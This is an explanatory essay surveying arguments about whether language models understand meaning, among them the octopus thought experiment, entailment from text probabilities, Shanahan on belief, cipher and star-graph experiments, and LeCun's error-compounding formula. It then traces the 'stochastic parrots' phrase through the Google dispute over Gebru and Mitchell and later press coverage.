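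Michael defends the octopus as an illustration rather than a diagnostic test. He quotes Bender's remark in the conference chat that the point "isn't really whether O could fool A", but what is missing from O's input. That fits most of the article, but not the appendix on arithmetic, which gives a specific problem and states that no pure language model can solve it.

### What grounding data can add

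Bender and Koller accept that if form comes with grounding data, "meaning can conceivably be learned", to the extent that the data represent the communicative intent. They mention text paired with photographs, conversations with notes on whether the speakers understood each other, and datasets in which people have marked one sentence as following from another. They call the work on photographs and conversations exciting. Gyges is therefore wrong to say that their article treats text-only models as the field's entire frontier.

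One of Bender and Koller's examples concerns Java. Much of the code on GitHub includes unit tests, short pieces of code that check other code. A test might check that a function called "double" returns 8 when given 4. They concede that such tests are "a weak form of interaction data" from which a system could conceivably learn what Java means. They add that the developer would have to equip the system to recognise and interpret the tests, and that the system would then have "partial grounding in addition to the form".

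But a unit test is itself text. Suppose a model learned, without help from its developer, that statements in tests are usually true, and used this to work out what functions do. It would then have gained from form alone what the article counts as partial grounding. Whether a text is only form or also contains grounding would depend on what the learner could infer from it, and we would no longer learn much from the first premise.

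Because of this concession, the argument only partly applies to models trained on images. Captioned photographs connect the word "coconut" with what a coconut looks like, a connection O lacked. They help less with learning a word like "promise", and a caption rarely shows why somebody wrote it. So a model trained this way could learn part of the meaning relation, but the article gives no reason to think it could learn all of it.

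The concession applies most strongly to training on checkable tasks. When a model writes a program and a computer runs it, the score depends on what the program does. Bender and Koller define a program's meaning as the mapping from its inputs to its outputs. A model trained on the results of running code therefore has evidence about the meaning of a programming language in their sense, and their argument gives no reason to think it can't learn that meaning. The score may record only whether the whole program passed, but it comes from outside the text.

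Preference training lies somewhere in between. Like the notes on whether two speakers understood each other, a person's preference for one answer over another is a weak signal about intent, because it gives some indication of which answer served their purpose.

Gyges concludes that by the article's own standard, every model trained with reinforcement learning on signals like these has access to meaning. That conclusion is too strong, because models can meet the standard to different degrees. Passing a million Java tests, for example, teaches a model nothing about what a friend means by "I'm fine". Still, nobody can show that such a model lacks meaning by pointing out that text alone doesn't teach it, and that is a problem for the slogan.

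Bender's lectures don't make this adjustment. In the 2023 lecture on ChatGPT, Bender said that language models are "trained with just form" and so have not understood, although OpenAI had already used human preferences to train ChatGPT. In a February lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, Bender (2026) restates the 2020 argument with GPT-3 as the example. "Trained with just form" is an accurate description of GPT-3 as OpenAI first released it.

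### Whether the conclusion is built into the definition

Gyges also objects that the argument is circular. Its premises are that meaning, by definition, requires something outside language and that the training data are language. In Gyges's view, the conclusion that a model can't learn meaning from the data is then trivially true, and no observation could count against it.

This leaves out the third premise. The definition and the observation imply only that the training data don't contain meaning. They don't establish whether a system could infer meaning from those data, as the example of the moon and gravity shows.

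The objection succeeds against one defense of the argument. Michael reports that Bender has called it a "category error" to say that a system trained only on form understands meaning. If form and meaning are different kinds of thing, no performance in text could show that a system had learned meaning, and the claim is true by definition. Koller took a different position in the same conference chat, agreeing that unrestricted communication would eventually expose a learner trained only on form. Evidence could at least make that prediction more or less likely.

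A defender can base the argument on how models perform or on the definition of meaning, but should not switch between the two. Anyone who cites GPT-2's bad advice about bears as evidence for the argument has to accept GPT-3's better advice as evidence against it. A defender who relies on the definition can ignore both results, but can't use the definition to predict failures.

Bender and Koller anticipated the complaint about their definition of meaning. They say they chose it to be as general as possible, and that any account that reduces meaning to links between symbols ignores a core function of language, conveying intent. This is a fair reason to study intent, but it doesn't rule out that much of what people ordinarily call meaning lies in those links.

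### Meaning as conceptual role

Piantadosi and Hill argue that a word can have meaning without referring to anything. Their examples include words for things nobody can point to, such as "justice" and "perpetual motion machine". They also consider an ordinary object, the postage stamp. We can imagine stamps made of clear glass, stamps that exist only online, or ants that use a scent as a stamp. You understood the word before you thought of any of these, so understanding it can't consist of connecting it to everything it could refer to. Instead, you know roughly that people pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter so that somebody will deliver it.

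On this view, a word's meaning lies mainly in its conceptual role, which is how its concept relates to other concepts. For example, the concept of a postage stamp depends on the concepts of payment, letter and delivery. If the idea of payment changes, as it did when credit cards came in, the idea of a stamp changes too. Text contains a lot of evidence about these relations, so a system could learn many of them by predicting text.

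The examples without referents are a weaker objection than they seem. Bender and Koller define meaning by communicative intent and explicitly allow intents about abstract and imaginary things, which covers "justice". They can also appeal to an older puzzle from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. A person who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese dictionary can look up one word after another without ever learning what any of them means. So a network of relations between words, however large, seems to need some connection to the world.

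Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one part of a word's role, important for some concepts and not for others. They agree that the octopus lacks some of what people know about coconuts, such as what they look like. But they compare the octopus to people who talked about water before anyone knew it was H₂O, and whose concept of water was incomplete but not meaningless.

The two sides are closer than the slogans suggest. Bender and Koller write that BERT has "probably learned something about meaning", which they describe as a useful but incomplete reflection of actual meaning. Piantadosi and Hill would call it part of actual meaning. A practical difference remains, because if meaning is a matter of conceptual role, researchers can't tell what a model has learned by looking at its training data and have to examine its internal states.

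Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, question whether a speaker needs any contact with a thing to refer to it. Most people who mention the mathematician Peano have never met him. Their word refers to him because they belong to a community with a history of using the name, and a model trained on that community's writing may refer to him for the same reason. This could well be right about reference without settling whether the model understands the name, since "Peano" also refers to him in a printed encyclopaedia, which doesn't understand anything.

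### How much meaning a text gives away

The computer scientist William Merrill and several groups of co-authors have studied the third premise mathematically. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) examine entailment in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*. One sentence entails another if the second is true whenever the first is.

They start with imaginary speakers who pick sentences at random from those they believe. Suppose such a speaker says "John has at least two cats". The speaker must also believe "John has a cat", and so is exactly as likely to say that next as to repeat the first sentence. "John has three cats" is less likely to come next, because some speakers who said the first sentence don't believe it. For any sentences $x$ and $y$, then, $x$ entails $y$ exactly when

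$$p(xy) = p(xx)$$

where $p(xy)$ is the probability that a text begins with $x$ followed by $y$. Both sides are probabilities of strings, which is what a language model estimates. A perfect model of these speakers' text would therefore contain the information about which sentences entail which, although its training data included no cats.

Real people don't talk like this, so the second proof assumes speakers who weigh the information a sentence gives the listener against the effort of saying it. For them, $x$ entails $y$ exactly when

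$$\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\$)} = \frac{p(yy)}{p(y\$)}$$

where the dollar sign marks the end of the text. Roughly, $y$ is as redundant after $x$ as it would be after $y$ itself.

Using the formula is much harder than proving it. By their estimate, testing entailment between four-word sentences by counting alone would take about $10^{10}$ sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data. Ten-word sentences would take ten million times as many. A model would have to estimate the probabilities of sentences it had never seen.

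Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tested the formula on real models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2. On four broad collections of sentence pairs, it detected entailment well above chance, and generally did better with models that were better at predicting text. But entailed sentences were more likely to come next, the reverse of the theory's prediction that speakers avoid them.

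They favour the explanation that people repeat themselves more than the theory predicts, for instance when explaining something. In samples of ordinary writing, the share of sentences that followed from the sentences just before them ranged from 0.24% in Wikipedia to 1.88% in news articles. The theory predicts about 0.001% at most.

The theorem assumes something false about how people write, but the experiment still found traces of entailment in the probabilities of real models. This is evidence against the third premise as it applies to conventional meaning, because whether one sentence entails another depends on when each would be true. It is much weaker evidence about intent, since a model could have learned that two cats imply a cat without being able to find a cat or tell why anyone mentioned one.

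An earlier result favours the other side. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) examine the concession about unit tests. Their hypothetical learner may ask whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. If each expression has the same value in every context, as in simple arithmetic, the learner can succeed. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and labels each expression with the position of the first string that has the same value, so expressions with equal values get the same label.

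The method can fail when values depend on context. Suppose a function tests whether a number is smaller than a secret limit, which may be infinite. A learner that tries every number up to a million and always gets "true" can't tell whether the limit is a million and one or infinity. Trying more numbers doesn't settle the question as long as the answer is always "true".

The proof supports Bender and Koller's caution about unit tests, but it requires the learner to be right in every case. A person restricted to the same questions would also fail to meet that standard. If the numbers can't exceed a known maximum, a short search finds the limit. Merrill and his co-authors expect a similar result for natural language but say they have not proved one.

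### What a defender can still hold

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in a 2022 survey of researchers in language processing, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. In a chapter of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), the philosopher Thomas Icard, the linguist Christopher Potts and others found no definitive reason to think that such models could never achieve understanding, but also no reason to be sure that they could.

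A defender of the argument can still hold that text leaves out things people rely on when they learn and use language. The octopus can't recognise a coconut, and refining conceptual role theory doesn't change that. The parrots paper's warning about fluent text also still applies. A took "Cool idea, great job!" as a sign of understanding, and a reader can make the same mistake with any chatbot, however it was trained.

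Speakers' intent remains the best basis for defending the argument. Bender uses an exchange about the weather to show that a speaker's meaning goes beyond the text. A wonders whether to take an umbrella and asks if it is raining. B says yes. A takes this as advice to bring the umbrella, and B replies, "I didn't say that." The words alone don't settle what B meant. But a human reader also has to infer it, and does so from experience of similar conversations. Written text contains a great many of these, so the example doesn't show that a model couldn't learn to make the same inference.

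Critics of systems trained on more than text might instead argue that these systems have no intents of their own, as the parrots paper says of language models. That argument is different from Bender and Koller's, because they define understanding as working out a speaker's intent from an expression, which doesn't require the one who understands to intend to say anything.

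## Careful arguments from next-token prediction

Bender and Koller argued from what the training data leave out, whereas the arguments behind "just autocomplete" start from the training task. Four of them, all from 2022 to 2024, are much more careful than the slogan. Murray Shanahan recommends caution with words such as "knows". The other three arguments, by Thomas McCoy and colleagues, by Yann LeCun, and by Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan, concern the mistakes models make. A person could accept all four and still think language models understand a good deal.

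### What a bare model answers

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, considers what somebody is really asking when they give a language model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was". In his account, they are asking which words are likely to come next, given how words are distributed in a vast body of human text, rather than who first walked on the Moon, though "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to both questions.

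"The Shire" is an equally good continuation of "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to". The model performs the same task in both cases, even though it matters a lot to a reader that Armstrong was a real person and Frodo is fictional.

Shanahan then compares how a person, Bob, and a simple chatbot answer when asked which country lies south of Rwanda. Bob says he thinks it's Burundi, and the chatbot says the same. Bob can check a map, ask somebody who has been there and change his mind, and he answers because he wants to tell the questioner something. The model inside the chatbot can do none of this. Shanahan concludes that knowing which word tends to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing where Burundi is.

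Shanahan's argument is about when a word applies. He accepts that a model encodes knowledge as an encyclopaedia does, including everyday knowledge that no encyclopaedia contains. But he objects to saying that it "believes" or "knows" in the full sense, because people use those words for creatures that can find out they were wrong.

The argument depends on separating the model from the system around it. A model only returns probabilities for the next token, and only when other software calls it. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) describes how a chatbot adds two loops. The inner loop draws tokens until a reply is complete, and the outer loop alternates between the user's messages and the replies. Developers can then add image input, web search, the ability to run code, or a robot's camera and arms.

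Shanahan thinks the word "belief" needs fewer caveats with each addition. In his example, a text-only chatbot can't walk over and check whether a pot is full of water, but a robot might be able to. An assistant that searches the web before answering is somewhere in between, so his warning applies less to many current products than to a base model.

### Shanahan on the word "just"

Shanahan wrote in his article that a bare model doesn't really know anything "because all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". Several readers took him to mean that chatbots are nothing but next-token predictors, and Grzankowski and two co-authors wrote a paper against that claim. In the 2024 note, Shanahan rejects that reading and regrets having invited it. He says he meant nothing metaphysical by words like "just", "really" and "literally". He used "Language models do not literally have beliefs"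 as shorthand for the milder claim that "belief" isn't always the right word for what lies behind a model's statement, even where it would be right for a person who said the same thing. He also wishes he had written that many intelligent tasks can be "cast as" next-token prediction rather than "reduced to" it.

The article partly supports him. In it, Shanahan considers the objection that a model which solves new reasoning problems must be doing more than "just" next-token prediction. He replies that, as a matter of engineering, next-token prediction is what the model does, and that it is surprising how much this is enough to achieve. He adds that pasting together fragments of the training text could not solve such problems, and that models don't work that way. This contradicts the parrots paper if its phrase "stitching together" means quotation. *Existential Conversations with Large Language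 Models* (2024), which Shanahan co-wrote, calls current models "surely more than 'stochastic parrots'", but finds little reason to believe a chatbot that says it is conscious.

Shanahan's strongest claim in the 2022 article is that a bare model's internal mechanisms, "whatever they are", cannot in themselves be sensitive to whether a sentence is true. This follows from the description of a bare model if "sensitive" means able to check the sentence against the world. But if he means that nothing inside the model differs between true and false sentences, the claim is empirical, and only examining models can settle it.

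Post-training also complicates Shanahan's paraphrase of the question. For a model trained on human preferences, he amends it to ask which words *that raters would approve of* are likely to follow. This works well enough for the chatbots of 2022. For a model trained on mathematics problems with checkable answers, it would ask which words *that lead to a correct answer* are likely to follow. The paraphrase would then refer to truth, at least in mathematics.

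### Likely sentences and unlikely ones

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) used the training task of language models to predict their mistakes. That task is autoregression, which means predicting each word from the words before it. The method comes from the study of animals and people, where researchers work out what problem a system developed to solve and then ask which abilities and quirks that would produce. For example, Clark's nutcracker is a bird that stores thousands of seeds a year and has to find them months later. It does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, a relative that depends much less on stored seeds.

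Language models are trained to predict the next word of internet text. McCoy and colleagues inferred from this that models would do better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal difficulty, and better when the correct answer is likely text. They expected the likelihood of the input to have a smaller effect. These predictions are most interesting for tasks where a rule fixes the answer, because likelihood should be irrelevant there.

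Their main example is the shift cipher, which moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". To decode a message, one moves every letter back, and the procedure is the same whatever the message says. A model's task can be written with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \, P(\text{output})$$

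The first factor on the right measures how well the coded message fits a candidate answer, and the second measures how likely that answer is as a piece of text. Only one answer fits a rot-13 message, so the second factor makes no difference for a perfect decoder. But when a model's decoding is slightly uncertain, the second factor biases it towards the more likely sentence.

To test this, the researchers took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They swapped some words for improbable ones of the same length to get "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" They then shuffled the middle of that sentence to get a third, very unlikely version, "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

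GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. The pattern held for other tasks. GPT-4 reversed lists of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% of the time when it wasn't.

Rare tasks caused trouble too. GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which is the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it got the answer wrong when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31. It was also asked to decode a message whose letters had been shifted 12 places, a shift over 100 times rarer in internet text than 13. The message read "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." GPT-4's answer, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet," was fluent and had the right number of words but had almost nothing to do with the message.

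This is good evidence that a model's training affects its work on tasks that look nothing like prediction, but weaker evidence about next-token prediction in particular. The experiments compared sentences and tasks, not training methods, and any statistical system that learned from the same text, including one like BERT that fills in blanks, might favor ordinary sentences.

McCoy and colleagues argue that some tasks are harder for language models than others, not that models can't do the harder ones. They mostly used the simplest prompts and expected better prompting to raise the scores. They also set aside the effects of instruction tuning, on the assumption that the much longer pretraining stage matters more. They describe language models as a new type of intelligence that should be studied on its own terms, which is nearly the opposite of what people usually mean by "glorified autocomplete".

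### The same test on a reasoning model

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) examined whether further training would remove the effect. They repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem in a hidden chain of thought before answering.

On the shift cipher, o1 was right 92% of the time when the answer was among the likeliest sentences and 47% when it was among the least likely, compared with 51% and 13% for GPT-4. Its error rate was 84% lower than GPT-4's on the likeliest sentences but only 39% lower on the least likely. The accuracy gap between the two kinds of sentence was, if anything, slightly wider for o1, at 45 percentage points compared with 38.

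At first, o1 seemed to do rare tasks almost as well as common ones. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters, a much rarer task, with 99.9%. Scores this close to 100% could hide a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. o1 then did better on the more common version of each. It was better at sorting words that all began with "i" into alphabetical order than into reverse order, and better at decoding less likely sentences from rot-13 than from a shift of 12.

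o1 also generally used more hidden reasoning tokens when the correct answer was unlikely. It used far more to form acronyms from the second letters of words than from the first letters, although its accuracy was almost the same on both tasks.

These numbers describe GPT-4 as of June 2023 and a preview from September 2024, so they don't show how often a current model fails at ciphers. The comparative prediction may well hold for longer, and researchers have found a cleaner way to test it. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) describes a test in which two small models, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2, have to name the shift behind a string of random letters. A random string contains no message, so all 26 shifts are equally plausible, and a consistent preference for one must come from the model.

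### Errors that compound

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, drew a much harsher conclusion from the way models write. The Japanese-language page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces the posts in which he set out the argument. Let $e$ be the probability that any given token takes the text out of the "tree" of correct answers. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability

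$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

With $e = 0.01$, an answer of 100 tokens is correct with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. For 1,000 tokens, the probability is $0.99^{1000}$, or about one in 23,000. LeCun accepts that training can reduce $e$ but says it can't remove the problem. He adds that training on human preferences doesn't remove it either, since the model still generates one token after another.

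A lower error rate still helps a great deal. If $e$ is 0.0001, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct about 90% of the time. Under the formula, answers eventually fail as they get longer, but how soon depends entirely on $e$.

The arithmetic is correct. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three assumptions behind it: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error.

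In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024, LeCun himself calls independence "a very strong assumption". Suppose 1% of all tokens are wrong, but they all occur in one answer out of ten, perhaps because the training text covered some subjects badly. The other nine answers are then correct, however long they are. The average error rate is the same as before, but the chance of a correct answer no longer falls exponentially with length.

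A constant error rate is also doubtful. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) divides tokens into a few key ones, where the text could go wrong, and a large remainder that grammar and context largely determine. With $k$ key tokens, the probability of a correct answer becomes

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e_{\text{key}})^{k}\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

If 20 of an answer's 1,000 tokens are key tokens with a 1% error rate, and the rest have a 0.001% error rate, the whole answer is correct about 81% of the time.

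But most of that improvement comes from assuming fewer errors overall. If errors are independent and their average rate stays the same, spreading them unevenly makes a fully correct answer slightly less likely. The two-rate model avoids LeCun's conclusion only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text and errors at other tokens become negligible. That seems plausible for a chatty email, but a long proof may need new decisions on every page, which would make the decline exponential again, though slower.

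### Whether a model can recover

The third assumption matters most. *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a model can write down a wrong estimate, then notice and correct it before giving its final answer. In that case, the chance of ending up wrong rises and then falls as the text goes on, which the formula doesn't allow.

Miranda proposes comparing LeCun's formula with a model that has two states, on track and off track, and some chance of returning. If $r$ is the probability of returning at each token, the share of time spent on track settles at

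$$\frac{r}{e+r}$$

If $e$ stays at 0.01 and $r$ is 0.1, a text of 1,000 tokens ends on track about 91% of the time, compared with 0.004% under LeCun's formula. The value of $r$ is invented for illustration, and Miranda leaves the choice between the two models to experiments. But any fixed chance of recovery, however small, keeps the probability of ending on track from falling to zero.

A defender could save the formula by saying that a text with a corrected mistake never left the tree of correct answers, since a correct ending was still within reach. $e$ would then count only mistakes from which the model never recovers. Nobody could estimate it by counting wrong tokens, and there would no longer be any reason to think it is as high as 1%.

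*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) still makes this assumption. It measures how far an output is from a correct one and assumes that adding text never reduces that distance. This is reasonable for copying out a long number but less so for code, one of the paper's examples, where the distance is the number of failed tests. A program may fail a test because of a faulty function, then pass once a later line redefines that function.

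Outside checks make it easier for a model to recover from mistakes. A program that tests each step of a proof can reject a bad step and have the model try again. Rethlas used this kind of loop of writing and checking to find its counterexample. Miranda therefore thinks the useful comparison is between models with and without a checker, and sees no need to abandon models that write in order.

PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar* reports LeCun repeating the conclusion in September 2025. In the 2024 interview he gave a related reason for it, that a model spends the same computation on every token whether the question is easy or hard. He expected systems that plan their answers to arrive within a few years, but with a design very different from today's language models. o1, which appeared six months after the interview, spends more computation on harder questions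 simply by writing more tokens, as the cipher tests showed.

None of this concerns understanding. The formula would apply equally to a typist who makes one error in every hundred keystrokes and can't delete it, but those errors wouldn't show that the typist can't read. LeCun does deny that language models understand the physical world, but for a different reason. Small children learn about gravity and solid objects by watching, and he thinks most of what they learn never appears in text. In the same interview he says that larger models "tend to really understand more about language".

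### A star-shaped graph

LeCun's argument assumes that training has produced a fairly accurate predictor, which then makes occasional errors as it writes. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) ask whether training can fail to produce such a predictor in the first place. In pretraining and instruction tuning, a model predicts each token from the *correct* earlier tokens, a method known as teacher forcing. When the model is in use, it continues from its own output. They argue that the correct earlier tokens supplied in training can give away too much of the answer.

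Their test uses a star-shaped graph, with several arms leading out from a central node. In a small example, the centre is node 7 and the three arms are 2-9-4, 5-1-8 and 3-6-0. The model receives all the connections in random order, along with a start node, 7, and a goal node, 8. It has to write the path between them, which is 7, 5, 1, 8. The node numbers are random labels that change from one graph to the next, so memorising paths doesn't help.

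This is easy to solve by working backwards from 8. The only connection into 8 comes from 1, and the only connection into 1 comes from 5, so you get the whole path without any choices. Working forwards, the only real choice is the first step, where 2, 5 and 3 all look equally good.

During training, however, the model is given the correct start of the path at every position. When it predicts 1, it already has "7, 5", so it can find the connection that begins with 5 and copy the other end. It can predict 8 from 1 in the same way, and so get every later step right without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer for cues.

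That leaves the first step, where the cheat doesn't work. To get it right, the model must learn to trace the path back from the goal, and the only remaining signal is whether its first step was correct. A procedure that gets most of the backward steps right and one wrong arrives at some arbitrary node, so it earns no more credit than a guess. If there are $|C|$ candidate operations for each of $l$ steps, the search covers

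$$|C|^{l}$$

combinations, with nothing to indicate that the model is getting closer. The later steps could have taught it the procedure bit by bit, but the cheat has already used them up.

So the model picks one of the arms at random and follows it to the end. With $d$ arms, it is right about $1/d$ of the time. Bachmann and Nagarajan found this in small models trained from scratch, in the larger pretrained GPT-2, and in Mamba, which has a different internal design. The models had learned up to 200,000 training graphs perfectly, and the test graphs were new but had exactly the same shape.

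The researchers also tested this explanation. When they gave a model a random first step, it almost always followed that arm to the end, whether or not the arm led to the goal. When they trained models to write the path backwards, from goal to start, even small ones learned the task. When they hid the correct earlier steps during training, which made the cheat impossible, models learned some of the easier graphs, but on most graphs they couldn't fit even the training examples. These results are strong evidence that the training set-up caused the failure.

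### How far the star-graph result reaches

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that something similar affects harder tasks, such as writing a story that opens with a conflict and explains it later, because the writer has to work out the backstory before writing the opening. They did not test this, and later work suggests the failure is easier to avoid than they thought.

*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) confirmed that standard training fails even on graphs of nine nodes. Frydenlund then found several small changes that let models learn the task while still training on next-token prediction. One was to replace some of the correct earlier steps with blanks or random nodes, so that the model can no longer rely on copying from the previous step and has to learn parts of the longer search. Frydenlund concludes that the broader claim against next-token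 prediction is "unfounded, or at least extremely limited". However, his fixes worked less well as the graphs grew, so some of the original worry remains.

Nagarajan himself helped to find a more surprising exception. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) trained models to memorise one large star-shaped graph instead of reading a new graph in each prompt. During training, the models saw every connection but only some of the complete paths. They then had to give the first step towards endpoints whose full paths they had never seen. On stars of up to 50,000 nodes, they did this with as much as 100% accuracy, even when training rewarded only the first step.

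The models succeeded because they had stored the nodes of each arm close together internally. They could then find the right first step by picking the neighbour of the centre stored nearest to the goal, without tracing the path. Noroozizadeh and colleagues can't fully explain why training produces this arrangement when a plain table of connections would have fitted the data equally well. They also reproduced the original failure for graphs given in the prompt, so their result doesn't overturn the earlier one.

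Other researchers have responded to the failure by changing the training objective. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that a model also trained to predict the order of later tokens solved a star with five arms perfectly, while a model with ordinary next-token training did not. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) have a model run several steps ahead internally before it outputs certain tokens. This method beat ordinary training on mazes and Sudoku.

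*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) points out that some groups generate new graphs throughout training, while Bachmann and Nagarajan used a fixed set of 200,000. Learning from the fixed set is harder, which explains why the same method can do well in one paper and poorly in another.

The star graph task shows that a model can write a tidy, confident path without having worked out where it leads. One could fairly say that such a model doesn't understand the task. But the same kind of network, still using next-token prediction, learns the task when the path runs backwards.

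The mechanism also depends on the model being given correct earlier tokens, but in reinforcement learning the model continues from its own text. A model that reasons before it answers could first write out the path backward from the goal, then read the first step off the end.

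## How the phrases spread beyond the papers

"Stochastic parrots" is much easier to trace than the "autocomplete" phrases. It began in a known paper, then appeared in a public dispute, in headlines and in a vote by linguists.

### The dispute at Google

The parrots paper was in the news three months before Bender and Gebru presented it. Gebru led Google's Ethical AI team with Mitchell, and in November 2020 Megan Kacholia, a vice president at Google Research, told her to retract the paper. Gebru told MIT Technology Review (2020) that she spent Thanksgiving Day writing a six-page response to whatever criticism she could gather, and sent it hoping for a conversation "rather than just further orders". Kacholia replied the following Monday, she said, asking her to confirm that she had either retracted the paper or taken the authors' names off it.

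On December 2, Gebru announced on Twitter that Google had forced her out. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told staff in an email quoted by VentureBeat that Gebru had said she would leave if Google didn't meet her demands, and that the company accepted "her decision to resign". Gebru said she had asked to negotiate a last date after her vacation, and that Google cut off her email account before she got back. Both sides agree that she had raised the possibility of leaving, but they disagree about whether she had resigned.

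According to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), Dean also defended the decision about the paper, writing that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased, and that Google had been given only a day to review it. The draft mentioned some of the recent work but argued that this work hadn't gone far enough. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, wrote that the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review.

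The paper may not have been the only cause of Gebru's dismissal. Platformer published another of her emails under the title *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Gebru said she didn't think it was just about the paper. By December 15, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition that called her dismissal "unprecedented research censorship".

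Google fired Mitchell on February 19, 2021. The company had locked her out of her email account the month before, and a source told Axios that she had been searching it for evidence to support Gebru's complaints of discrimination. In a statement printed in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), Google accused her of breaking its code of conduct and security policies by taking confidential documents and other employees' private data. Bloomberg News' *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga* (2021) quotes Mitchell as writing that Gebru's dismissal had traumatised the team and that "we are being increasingly punished for that trauma". Also on February 19, Google finished its investigation of Gebru's departure and announced changes to its policies, but didn't publish the findings.

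### What the first reports stressed

For those three months, most people could read only summaries of the paper. Bender gave MIT Technology Review the draft but asked the magazine not to publish it.

The magazine's December 4 summary followed the paper fairly closely, setting out its warnings about cost, training data, misdirected research and deceptively fluent text. The claim that later made the phrase famous, that language models don't understand language, appeared only in passing, under misdirected research, as something that "most AI researchers acknowledge". The summary didn't explain the parrot in the paper's title.

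Other outlets covered less of the paper. Fortune (2020) said it was about racial bias in language models. The New Republic did explain the parrots, as a reference to "mimicry and impersonation", but it presented mimicry as a rudimentary way of understanding language, which the paper does not argue.

Bender's web page *Stochastic Parrots* lists a selection of 24 pieces of press coverage from December 2020 to April 2022. Ten have Google or Gebru in the headline, and others mention ethics, the environment or the list of "bad words" used to filter training data. Only one headline, on a Spanish-language article in the magazine *Science for the People*, mentions parrots. Bender chose the pieces, and headlines are a poor guide to what articles contain, but it seems clear that the early coverage was mostly about Google and its researchers.

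Linguists picked up the phrase sooner. Language Log, a group blog on linguistics, ran a post titled "Stochastic parrots" in June 2021.

### LaMDA, ChatGPT and a magazine profile

In June 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, said publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. This gave journalists a reason to ask Bender about machine minds rather than about Google's treatment of its staff. Her list of press appearances, *Media*, includes BBC News on June 13 and, on June 14, Al Jazeera and her own Guardian article on how human-like programs exploit people's empathy. She also counts two LaMDA stories, from Motherboard and Wired, as coverage of the parrots paper. Motherboard's headline, "Google's AI Isn't Sentient, But It Is Biased and Terrible", still included the older complaint about bias.

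OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and a million people signed up within five days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, used the phrase "stochastic parrot" in a tweet that week. Bender's own account helps explain why the phrase suited the moment. In *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), an interview recorded in October 2024, she recalls that she and her co-authors thought they were "on thin ice" with the part of the paper about generated text. In late 2020, people mostly used language models inside other systems, for instance to choose the likeliest transcription of a recording. There, the content comes from the person speaking, and the model only helps work out what they said. With ChatGPT, many people began reading text that had no such speaker behind it.

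The longest popular account of Bender's views is Elizabeth Weil's profile *You Are Not a Parrot*, which New York magazine published at the end of February 2023. Weil (2023) wrote that "stochastic parrot" had "entered the tech lexicon", though not quite in the way Bender intended, since technology executives loved it. The profile quotes most of the definition from the paper and lists the arguments about bias, undocumented data, climate and outdated language, so popular accounts did not always drop the reasons. Weil writes at one point that Gebru and Mitchell lost their jobs after the paper came out, but her own dates, a few lines later, show that both had lost them before then.

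The headlines of two later interviews with Bender mentioned parrots but left out "stochastic". In March 2023, the Italian newspaper La Repubblica's headline quoted her as calling ChatGPT only a parrot. Le Monde's headline in October 2024 was "Chatbots are like parrots, they repeat without understanding".

### The word-of-the-year vote

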